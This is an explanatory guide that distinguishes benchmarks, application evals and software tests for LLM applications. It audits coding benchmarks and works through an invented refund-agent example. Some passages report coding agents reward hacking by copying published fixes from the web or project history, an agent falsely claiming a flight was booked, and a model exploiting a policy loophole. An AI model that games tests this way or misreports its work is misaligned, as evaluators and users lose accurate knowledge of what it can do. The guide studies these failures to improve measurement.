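# Benchmarks, application evals and software tests for systems built on language models

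## What benchmarks, application evals and software tests each measure

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies usually give an LLM instructions, documents to read and other software to operate before offering it to customers. The resulting product, such as a support assistant or a coding tool, is called an LLM application. Teams test these applications in three ways. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with fixed scoring, which people use to compare models across organisations. An application eval (short for evaluation) measures how well one application does its job on tasks that resemble its real use. A software test automatically checks whether a stated condition holds, and either passes or fails.

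People easily confuse benchmarks, application evals and software tests because all three feed inputs to a system and judge its outputs. They may then take a good result on one as evidence for something only another could show.

### The parts of an LLM application

The example is an online shop, which is invented, as are its numbers. The shop runs a refund agent on its support page. An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing a tool and reading the result until the job is finished. This one reads the refund policy, looks up orders and may refund up to $100 without human approval.

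The shop uses a vendor's model over the internet. The shop's engineers wrote the prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every conversation. A retrieval step searches the policy documents and copies passages that look relevant into the model's input. The agent has three tools: one finds an order, one issues a refund and one passes a case to a member of staff. The harness is the code that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and handles its output. To issue a refund, the model writes a request such as "refund order 5512, $64", and the harness carries it out or rejects it.

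Any of these parts can cause an error in a refund even when the model works well. The retrieval step may fetch last year's policy. The order tool may return a price in cents when every other figure is in dollars. The harness may lose the order number when it trims a long conversation.

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product: a lower default for how hard the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a new line in the prompt that limited the length of replies. The API that outside developers use to reach the same models was not affected, so benchmarks run through it in those weeks should not have shown a drop.

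A model can also score well on a benchmark while the product built on it is useless. *What are AI Evals?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. Its makers need to know whether it picked the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer that the order was cancelled. A high score on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions is little evidence of either, because the benchmark doesn't involve the company's systems.

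Researchers disagree about how much the harness, the code surrounding the model, affects scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The scores of six leading models in the standardised harness differed by at most 4.9 points.

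Most such comparisons run each harness only once, though, and an agent's score varies even between identical runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation by running seven models in three coding harnesses and then repeating the same combinations unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness came out ahead across the models. On a larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, the data ruled out a gap of more than 5 points between harnesses in eight of twelve comparisons. Some models still showed large gaps. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below both others with one model, apparently because it did not continue replies that had hit a length limit, but 14 points above one of them with another model.

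Wider surveys help estimate how much harnesses affect scores, but they don't settle the question. In *OfficePrism* (2026), ten models did office tasks in five harnesses, and the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 points. Some of that gap would appear even if harnesses made no difference, because five noisy scores would differ by chance. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits one statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and estimates that the range of model effects is 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

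So the choice of model probably matters more, on average, than the choice among well-made harnesses, and a team has good reason to look at model scores. But that average comes from other people's harnesses, so it doesn't rule out any problem in the team's own. Nobody outside the shop, for example, has ever run the refund agent's harness.

### What all three kinds have in common

Benchmarks, evals and software tests have the same basic parts. A task is one test case, with its input and its criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at the task. A grader decides whether the trial succeeded, and it may be code, a model or a person. The results of many trials are combined into an aggregate result, which somebody uses to make a decision.

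In one task for the refund agent, a customer writes that a pair of headphones has stopped working. The headphones cost $64 and arrived twelve days ago, and the policy allows refunds within thirty days. The agent should find the order, check the policy and refund $64. For each trial, the team starts from a fresh copy of the order database, sends in the customer's message and keeps a transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls and results. The grader for this task is a few lines of code that check the database for exactly one new refund, of $64, against that order.

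It is worth having the grader check the database rather than the agent's closing message, because a flight-booking agent can say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the trial ends (in this example, whether the reservation exists).

Because a model's output varies between runs, the same task can pass on one trial and fail on the next, so teams run each task several times. Suppose the shop has 40 tasks and runs each five times. If 172 of the 200 trials succeed, the overall success rate is 86%. (These numbers are invented, like the rest.) That rate doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Thirty tasks might pass every time while the other ten pass on only 22 of their 50 trials, or occasional failures might be spread across the tasks. In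 the first case, the system would fail customers with one of those ten problems more than half the time on average.

A team has to know what decision it will make with the results before it writes any tasks, because choosing a cheaper model and approving a new prompt call for different comparisons. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends starting this way in *Best Practice* (2026), its guide for outside evaluators. Evaluators should first establish why they are evaluating, since the purpose shapes which benchmarks they use, how they score and what they report.

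### One test of each kind for the refund agent

No public benchmark covers the shop's refund policy. One of the nearest is τ²-Bench, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In its airline tasks, the model under test plays a support agent with a policy manual and tools for searching flights, changing bookings and issuing refunds. A second language model plays the customer. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a leaderboard from a service that passes requests on to models at many providers, sets out how the scoring works. Each task comes with a reference solution, which is a list of correct tool calls. After the conversation a program replays those calls on a fresh database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. It also searches the agent's messages for any figures the customer had to hear. The score for a trial is then

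reward = db_match × communicate_met

where each factor is 0 or 1. An agent that makes every booking change correctly and then quotes the wrong total gets nothing.

In one of the tasks, a customer wants to cancel a basic-economy ticket bought more than a day earlier without insurance. The policy forbids this, so a correct run leaves the database unchanged. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, refused in one run. In another, it cancelled the booking and promised a $208 refund. GPT-5.1 had the highest score on OpenRouter's list as of 20 November 2026, at 80.0%.

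A score like that is evidence of a model's general ability to follow a written policy while using tools. The shop can use it to decide which models to examine further, but not to estimate how often its own agent will get refunds right, because its policy, tools, prompt and customers differ from the benchmark's. Newer benchmarks are closer to the shop's situation. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, adds a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rule among 698 documents. This resembles the refund agent's retrieval step, but the documents are still those of a fictional bank.

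For an application eval, the shop writes tasks based on its own business. Most are requests the agent should grant, like the one about the headphones. In some, the thirty days have passed and the agent should refuse politely. In one, a $140 coffee machine has arrived broken, and the agent should ask a staff member for approval. In another, the order belongs to someone else. The team runs the whole application, with the current prompt, the real policy documents and tools that act on a copy of the order system. The result, the 86% given earlier, is an estimate of how often the agent handles such requests correctly. Its accuracy depends on how closely the 40 tasks resemble what customers send.

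The $100 limit must hold every time, so a success rate of 86%, or even 99%, is too low. The shop's engineers therefore write the limit into the harness and check it with a software test that doesn't use the model. The test sends the harness a prewritten tool call for a $140 refund with no approval on file, and asserts that the payment function never runs. One run is enough, since the same code with the same input gives the same result. A second test, with a refund of exactly $100, checks that the limit hasn't become too strict.

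Even if none of the eval's 200 trials produced an oversized refund, that would be weak evidence that the agent never issues one. An agent with a 1 in 200 chance of doing so on each independent attempt would still get through 200 trials without an oversized refund with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The software test also misses some failures. An agent that turned every customer away would pass it, and so would one that refunded the coffee machine in two payments of $70, if the engineers had only thought to limit single payments.

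The table sets the three kinds side by side.

| | Benchmark | Application eval | Software test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | A model, usually in a standard harness | One whole application: model, prompt, retrieval, tools and code | One stated condition, often in a single piece of code |
| Source of the tasks | A shared set, the same for everyone | The application's own use: real requests, known failures, cases the team writes | Requirements and past bugs |
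| What counts as correct | The scoring rules that come with the benchmark | Criteria that the team and its experts set | The condition itself |
| Runs needed | Every task at least once, with repeats to see how far the score moves | Several trials per task | One, if the code always gives the same output for the same input |
| Form of the result | A score, often a rank | A success rate with some uncertainty, and transcripts of the failures | Pass or fail |
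| Decision it serves | Which models to shortlist | Whether a version is better, or good enough | Whether a change may go in |
| Refund agent | 80.0% for the top model on airline tasks | 172 of 200 trials (invented) | Harness blocks a $140 refund without approval |

### What people mean by "eval"

Not everyone divides the field this way. Anthropic uses "eval" for any test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to the output. By that definition, the airline benchmark and the shop's set of refund requests are both evals. Husain and Shankar distinguish "model benchmarks" from "product evals", and nearly all their advice is about product evals.

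OpenAI has classified evals in several ways. Its *Evaluation best practices* lists three things the word "evals" may refer to: industry benchmarks, tests of one's own application, and standard numerical scores such as ROUGE, which measures how much of a text's wording overlaps with a reference text. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), written for business readers, contrasts "frontier evals" of models with "contextual evals" of one product or workflow. It acknowledges that frontier evals cannot show whether a model will perform in a specific business setting, although OpenAI advertises its models partly by their benchmark scores.

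Sources also differ on where evals end and software tests begin. Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing* uses the term "rule-based evals" for ordinary code that checks, for example, whether a generated colour palette has enough contrast to be legible. Most programmers would call that a unit test, a test of one small piece of a program. Thoughtworks' *LLM benchmarks, evals and tests* comes closest to the division in the table: benchmarks for comparing models, evals for understanding how a system behaves, and tests for checking that its behaviour stays within bounds.

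Official bodies also use these terms differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model, and notes in a footnote that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. NIST, the US standards institute, treats the benchmark as one tool among several. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

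"Harness" also has two meanings. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and collects the grades. Older writing often calls the agent harness a scaffold. In the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and by Liu and Han, "harness" always means the agent harness.

A team can adopt any of these usages, but people outside the team may misunderstand the term. "We ran the evals and the new model did better" may mean that the new model ranks higher on a public leaderboard, or that it resolved more of the shop's own refund requests. A manager deciding whether to switch models needs to know which result is meant.

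### Where the kinds overlap

Benchmarks, application evals and software tests are hard to tell apart by how they run, and coding benchmarks are the clearest case. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and grades its solution with the project's own test suite. As Anthropic describes it, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking those that already worked. Each trial therefore ends in ordinary software tests. A maintainer who sees them pass concludes that the patch can be merged, while a leaderboard reader uses the share of patches that passed to judge the model.

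Many teams use continuous integration, a system that runs their software tests automatically whenever somebody changes the code, and evals can run there too. OpenAI advises running evals on every change, and Thoughtworks suggests adding tests that fail when an eval score drops below an acceptable level. In its API guide, OpenAI compares writing evals to behaviour-driven development, in which programmers specify how a system should behave before they build it.

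An eval with a threshold prints "pass" or "fail" like any software test, but the result is less reliable. Suppose the shop sets the threshold at 84% and every trial has the same, independent 86% chance of success. The agent meets the shop's standard, yet a run of 200 trials will score below the threshold about 18% of the time by chance. An engineer who sees the $140 test fail should look for a bug, but if this eval fails by a point, the engineer should first run it again.

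The $100 limit can appear in both an eval and a software test. A sample eval from Anthropic for a support agent checks that the agent called its refund tool with an amount of at most 100. The shop should add that check to its own eval and keep the software test as well, because the two support different conclusions. The eval measures how often the agent tries to refund too much, while the software test shows that such an attempt, in the form the engineers thought of, is blocked. If the shop ran only the software test, it might never notice that the agent kept attempting forbidden refunds and sending each one to a member of staff. Running the eval alone would leave the shop relying on the agent's usual behavior to prevent losses.

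A public benchmark can serve more than one purpose. OpenRouter continuously runs the airline tasks from τ²-Bench to compare providers, since the same model can score differently depending on which company's servers run it. It sends customers' tool-using requests to the providers that do best. The tasks, the simulated customer and the grading are the same as when someone uses τ²-Bench to rank models, but OpenRouter takes a bad result to mean that the provider is serving the model badly, and sends the requests elsewhere. A team can therefore tell what kind of test it has by writing down what it will conclude and do if the result is bad, rather than by looking at the tooling.

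## Using public benchmark scores to shortlist models

The online shop has to pick a model before its engineers can build the refund agent, and dozens are on sale. Public benchmark scores can help the team narrow the choice to three or four in an afternoon. The team first looks for benchmarks whose tasks resemble the agent's job. It then checks that the scores come from runs with the same harness, effort setting and number of attempts. It also searches for audits of each benchmark and for signs that scores have bunched at the top. Finally, it keeps several candidates, since even scores that pass these checks are rarely precise enough to identify the best model.

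### The case for benchmarks

At this stage the shop has no prompt, tools or tasks of its own, so it can't run an application eval. It can read existing benchmark scores for free, because somebody else has paid for the runs. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists a cost of $26.54 per task for running that model through the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Every model is also tested on the same tasks and scored the same way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that other people can rerun most benchmarks because they are public.

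Kearns also gives a statistical reason for reading several benchmarks together. Each one is a noisy measurement of some ability, such as mathematical reasoning, and averaging many of them partly cancels out the errors, but only if the errors are independent. If five coding benchmarks all draw on open-source projects that the models saw in training, all five scores will be inflated, and so will their average.

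Scores on different tasks tend to rise and fall together, so a model's score on a benchmark about airline bookings is some evidence of how well it will handle refunds. Much of that correlation may come from model size. Earlier researchers had found one dominant factor in large tables of benchmark results and treated it as a general ability. Kearns fitted statistical models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard and concluded that the factor mostly reflected model size. A benchmark on almost any subject therefore helps separate weak models from strong ones, and the shop could drop a very small model on that evidence alone.

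The leading models differ less in general strength, so their particular strengths matter more. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the fifth version of its index in October, six models each ranked first on at least one of its nine benchmarks.

### Matching the job and the conditions

The public tasks closest to the refund agent's work are the retail support tasks in τ²-Bench, which Anthropic mentions alongside the airline bookings. The airline tasks and the banking questions in τ³-Bench come next, because both require the agent to apply a company's written rules. AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from the software company Zapier, is less similar but still involves following instructions with tools. Graduate-level physics is of little use here. The benchmarks closest to the job may not be current. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the firm's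 methods, now lists the τ³-Bench banking tasks among its legacy evaluations, so the firm may not have scored the newest models on them.

The team then checks how the testers obtained the scores. Vendors let buyers choose how much a model reasons before it answers, and this effort setting can matter more than the choice of model. In Artificial Analysis' October tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much. Leaderboards usually show the score at maximum effort. The shop's chat customers won't wait through long reasoning, so the shop should look for scores at a setting it could use.

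The harness has to match as well, because changing it can reverse the order of two models, despite the disagreement described in the previous section over how much harnesses matter on average. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gives scores on one coding benchmark in two harnesses, alongside the figures that the models' developers reported. One harness, Terminus-2, is a plain one in which the agent works only through a command line. The other, Codex, is OpenAI's own coding agent.

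| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

These models are no longer the latest, but the problem remains. GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures but loses by 6.2 in Terminus-2. Scores from the wrong harness would also mislead someone deciding whether to pay for the full model, because GPT-5.4 leads its smallest version, nano, by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 in Codex. A uniform harness treats every model alike, but it may suit some of them badly. The shop should give most weight to scores from a harness that resembles the one it plans to build.

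The number of attempts is easier to overlook. Some scores use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 50% chance of solving any task, independently on each attempt, would score 50% on pass@1 and 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, on pass@4. The refund agent gets one attempt per customer, so the shop should compare models' pass@1 scores.

Small gaps between scores may be due to chance, even when all the conditions match. FrontierCode 2.0, one of the nine benchmarks in the index, is a set of 132 coding tasks from the company Cognition. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October, at 46%, followed by three models at 42%. If the tasks are a random sample of coding work and each model attempts each one once, a score near 44% has a standard error of √(0.44 × 0.56 / 132), or about 4.3 points. Artificial Analysis ran every task three times and tested all the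 models on the same tasks, both of which reduce the error somewhat. Even so, a four-point lead is a poor reason to drop the other three models from a shortlist.

### How SWE-bench tasks work

Programmers and researchers have examined coding benchmarks more closely than most others, and the history of SWE-bench shows what an audit can find. SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and takes its tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the tasks work.

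Each task begins with an issue, a report of a bug or a missing feature, that the project's programmers have already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and a copy of the code from before the fix, and must change the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. As in the Verified version described earlier, those tests check that the fix works and that it breaks nothing else. The programmers' own fix, known as the gold patch, is the reference solution.

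The design yields realistic tasks with automatic grading. However, the programmers originally wrote the tests to check their own change, often after a long discussion that was not recorded in the issue. A test can therefore require details that someone reading only the issue could not know.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified. Developers then regularly quoted scores on it when they released models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

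### The first audit

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked any flaw they reported. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was an overly strict test. One issue, from the project pylint, is a request for a diagram-drawing tool to take account of type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

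Another 18.8% had tests that were too broad. For example, a single change to the mathematics library sympy fixed three bugs in a function that finds modular roots. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but its tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the 500. A model that failed those 82 and passed the rest would score roughly 84%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The benchmark may therefore have caused much of the apparent slowdown.

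### Contamination

Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible for them, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was missing from the issue. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the web framework involved, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. This is contamination, which means that a model was exposed during training to tasks or answers later used to test it. Contamination is hard to avoid when the tasks come from popular public code.

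To see how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to fifteen turns, varying its approach. All three models reproduced details of some original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to give the substance of the description and the corrected line of code. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this and then reviewed its published examples by hand.

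That is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how many points any of them gained, and the gain probably differs between models, so subtracting a fixed amount won't correct the scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the retracted recommendation

SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has longer tasks in four programming languages, 731 of them public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

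An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected each flagged task, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all 731. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of all 731. Neither review closely examined the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so both counts may be too low.

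The faults again included strict tests and incomplete task descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour.

Some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Since some flaws push scores down and others push them up, a reader can't correct for them by adding a few points to every model's score.

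The top score of 80.3% is odd because it means passing about 587 tasks, and the agent-assisted review left only 531 sound ones. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Lenient tests could account for around thirty of those. For the rest, a model might guess what a strict test checks for, or remember it from training.

A model might also look up the answer. In 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a model to review records of coding agents working on these benchmarks. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that some agents often found the published fix, on the web or in the project's own history, and copied it. When Cursor blocked access to those sources, scores fell sharply for some newer models, including its own, but hardly fell for an older one.

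Part of the fall may have occurred because agents without the internet lose access to ordinary documentation, not just published answers. Cursor had also been using older copies of the tasks, and SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from theirs. Even so, two agents with equal scores may have worked in very different ways, and one may be of little help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. The team should check whether the testers restricted access to published answers and whether anyone read the transcripts.

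### Coding benchmarks in late 2026

OpenAI named no successor to SWE-Bench Pro. Artificial Analysis had already replaced it with DeepSWE in its separate index of coding agents in June, because some models were copying solutions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 points to 76, overtaking Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which stood at 73. Neither product had changed, but a team choosing between them by that ranking would have picked Claude Code in May and Codex in July.

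By October, the coding tests that made up a quarter of the main Intelligence Index were FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents carry out technical jobs through a command line. An independent tester chose these benchmarks. Each laboratory decides what to put in its own launch announcements, so a team that wants rival models tested under the same conditions does better with an independent source.

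FrontierCode's tasks are private, like those of CursorBench, Cursor's in-house benchmark. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private tasks or answers. Secrecy makes contamination less likely, but outsiders have to trust that the benchmark's owner has looked for flaws. OpenAI could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because anyone can read the tasks.

### Saturation

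Benchmarks become less useful over time even when nobody cheats. As models improve, they solve nearly every solvable task, and their scores end up too close to the top to distinguish better systems from worse ones. This is called saturation. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a maker of code-review software, which at first saw little improvement in Claude Opus 4.5 because it tested the model on writing code in a single attempt, and the model's gains were on longer work. The improvement became much clearer when Qodo built a new set of agent tasks.

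As a benchmark becomes saturated, the gaps between models' scores shrink. The physics benchmark CritPt v2 has 70 research-level questions, and seven leading models solved 30 of them on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis therefore scores only the other 40. On those, GPT-6 Astra's best result was 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models answered all 30 excluded questions correctly, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full set, a gap of 6 points instead of 11.

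The stronger sign of saturation is that several rival models score close together near the top and each new release adds a point or less. A single high score is weaker evidence, because a new model may simply be much better. Testers retire saturated benchmarks quickly. MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench were once common in model launches and are now on Artificial Analysis' legacy list. The shop learns very little about how a vendor's model differs from its rivals when the vendor advertises a near-perfect score on a test from that list.

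### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A benchmark with sound tasks that no model has seen may still measure something other than the advertised ability. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is said to measure. GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, is a reasonable test of school math, but people have also used it as evidence of general logical reasoning, which is a much larger claim.

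In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About one in eight used only data that was easy to obtain, which can bias a test in ways its users don't notice. For instance, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on its questions is weak evidence that a model can handle harder numbers.

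Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In most of the others, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and covers only six academic conferences, so it leaves out tests that companies publish themselves. The shop can still use it to identify three things to look for on any benchmark's page: a definition of the ability being tested, an account of where the tasks came from, and some measure of error.

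A faulty grader can also make a benchmark score misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader was rejecting answers such as 96.12 because the expected answer had more digits (96.124991...). Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved chance, so no agent could have reproduced their figures exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

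Anthropic made both changes before it reported the new score, so the effect of each is unknown. It had a reason to look for errors because its own model had scored low, but a developer has no such reason when errors raise its model's score. The team should therefore look for audits by people with nothing to gain from the result, and treat a surprisingly high score with as much suspicion as a surprisingly low one.

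In one flight-booking task in τ²-Bench, the benchmark closest to the shop's work, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the reference solution. The grader marked it as a failure. Anthropic presents this as a creative solution that the test was too rigid to recognise. A shop may disagree, because an agent that finds loopholes in a refund policy could be expensive. Whether the mark was fair depends on what the business wants, which the benchmark's designers couldn't know.

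### What an overall rank hides

An index adds a second problem, because somebody has to decide how much each ability counts. When the refund agent's policy documents don't answer a question, it should say so and pass the case to a member of staff. If it makes up a plausible rule instead, it could promise a customer money that the shop doesn't owe. AA-Omniscience, one of the nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index, tests a similar ability. It measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer, using factual questions on many subjects.

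Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in November, behind Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate was 59% at maximum effort. The guessing rates for Google's Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October. The table shows the November index scores, except for Gemini 4 Argon, whose score is from October. Each model was run at its highest effort setting.

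| Model | Index score | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 are one point apart on the index, yet one guesses more than four times as often as the other. This can happen because avoiding guesses makes up 5% of the index and coding makes up 25%. If the index counts the guessing part as 100 minus the rate, the 39-point difference in guessing rates changes the overall score by about 2 points. An 8-point advantage in coding would cancel that difference, even though the refund agent will never write code.

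Models with the same score can differ even more. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on an earlier version of the index in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A month later, the firm put their guessing rates at 4% and 50%, respectively.

The guessing rate is calculated only over the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so the same rate means fewer wrong answers for a model that gets more questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the remaining 42%, which makes about five wrong answers per hundred questions. A model that answered 90% correctly and had a guessing rate of 50% would also give five. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so the difference between its number of wrong answers and Gemini's is smaller than their guessing rates of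 59% and 11% suggest.

The questions also test what a model remembers, while the refund agent is supposed to read the answer in a document. A model that guesses about history may behave well when instructed to rely on the policy alone. The shop should treat a high rate as a warning and write tasks about missing policies for its own eval, but it shouldn't rule a model out because of that rate.

Coding teams face the same difficulty with other rankings. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, which covers eleven fields from chip design to law, but called it bad at software engineering. A software company that chose by overall rank alone would have picked a model that was weak in the one field it needed. Most indexes publish their component scores, so a team can ignore the total and read the two or three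 components relevant to its work.

### Drawing up the shortlist

At this point, cost and speed can rule out a model that leads on quality. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest index score in November, 65, but took 44 minutes per task at its maximum setting. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Neon a score of 61, at about 21 minutes and $6.44 per task. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 for roughly a dollar per task. The index's tasks are much longer than a conversation about headphones, so these figures are useful for comparing models but not for predicting the shop's bill.

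The shop (whose choices are invented, though the scores are real) keeps three models. It keeps Gemini 4 Carbon because it seldom guesses and came first on AutomationBench in October, provided the shop can get access, since Google at first offered it only to selected users. It keeps GPT-6.2 Sol for its price. Claude Fable 5.2, set to a lower effort, will probably be too expensive, but the shop keeps it because if the strongest model available fails a task every time, the engineers will have reason to suspect the task or the prompt before the cheaper models.

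## Reading transcripts to find out how the application fails

The shop's engineers now build a first version of the refund agent on one of the three shortlisted models. They should read transcripts before they pick a metric to improve, such as accuracy or helpfulness. They don't yet know how the agent fails, so a metric chosen now could easily miss the most common failures.

Suppose a shop allows refunds within thirty days, but its agent's retrieval step still finds last year's policy, which allowed only fourteen. A customer whose kettle arrived twenty days ago asks for a refund, and the agent replies that it is too late. Public benchmarks can't detect this error because they don't test the agent on the shop's documents. A grader that rates replies for helpfulness might give this one four out of five, since it is clear, courteous and consistent with the policy the agent read. Even if the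 rating were one, the engineers couldn't tell from it whether to change the prompt, the model or the search.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One described ending up with a score of 4.6 out of ten and no idea what had caused it. Another asked colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness, which measures whether the retrieved documents support an answer. The best reply was that they would monitor for trends. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, but the cause applies to the refund agent too: several parts of an application can produce the same low score.

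A team can instead derive its metrics from failures it has observed. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* describes how NurtureBoss, which makes an AI assistant for apartment managers, did this. The team wrote free-form notes on its conversation logs, sorted the assistant's mistakes with dates into types and built tests for them. The success rate on dates rose from 33% to 95%. That figure doesn't measure the assistant's overall improvement, but a general score for "hallucination" or "toxicity" would be unlikely to have led the team to the problem with dates.

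The support for working in this order is mostly practitioners' experience. *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, a letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, calls a disciplined process of evals and error analysis the biggest single predictor of how fast a team improves its agent. It also warns against patching each mistake without looking for the cause.

### Error analysis, step by step

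Error analysis means reading transcripts, noting what went wrong, and sorting and counting the notes. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, adapt it from qualitative research and want a subject expert to read the transcripts. At the shop, that expert is the head of customer service, who has handled refunds for years.

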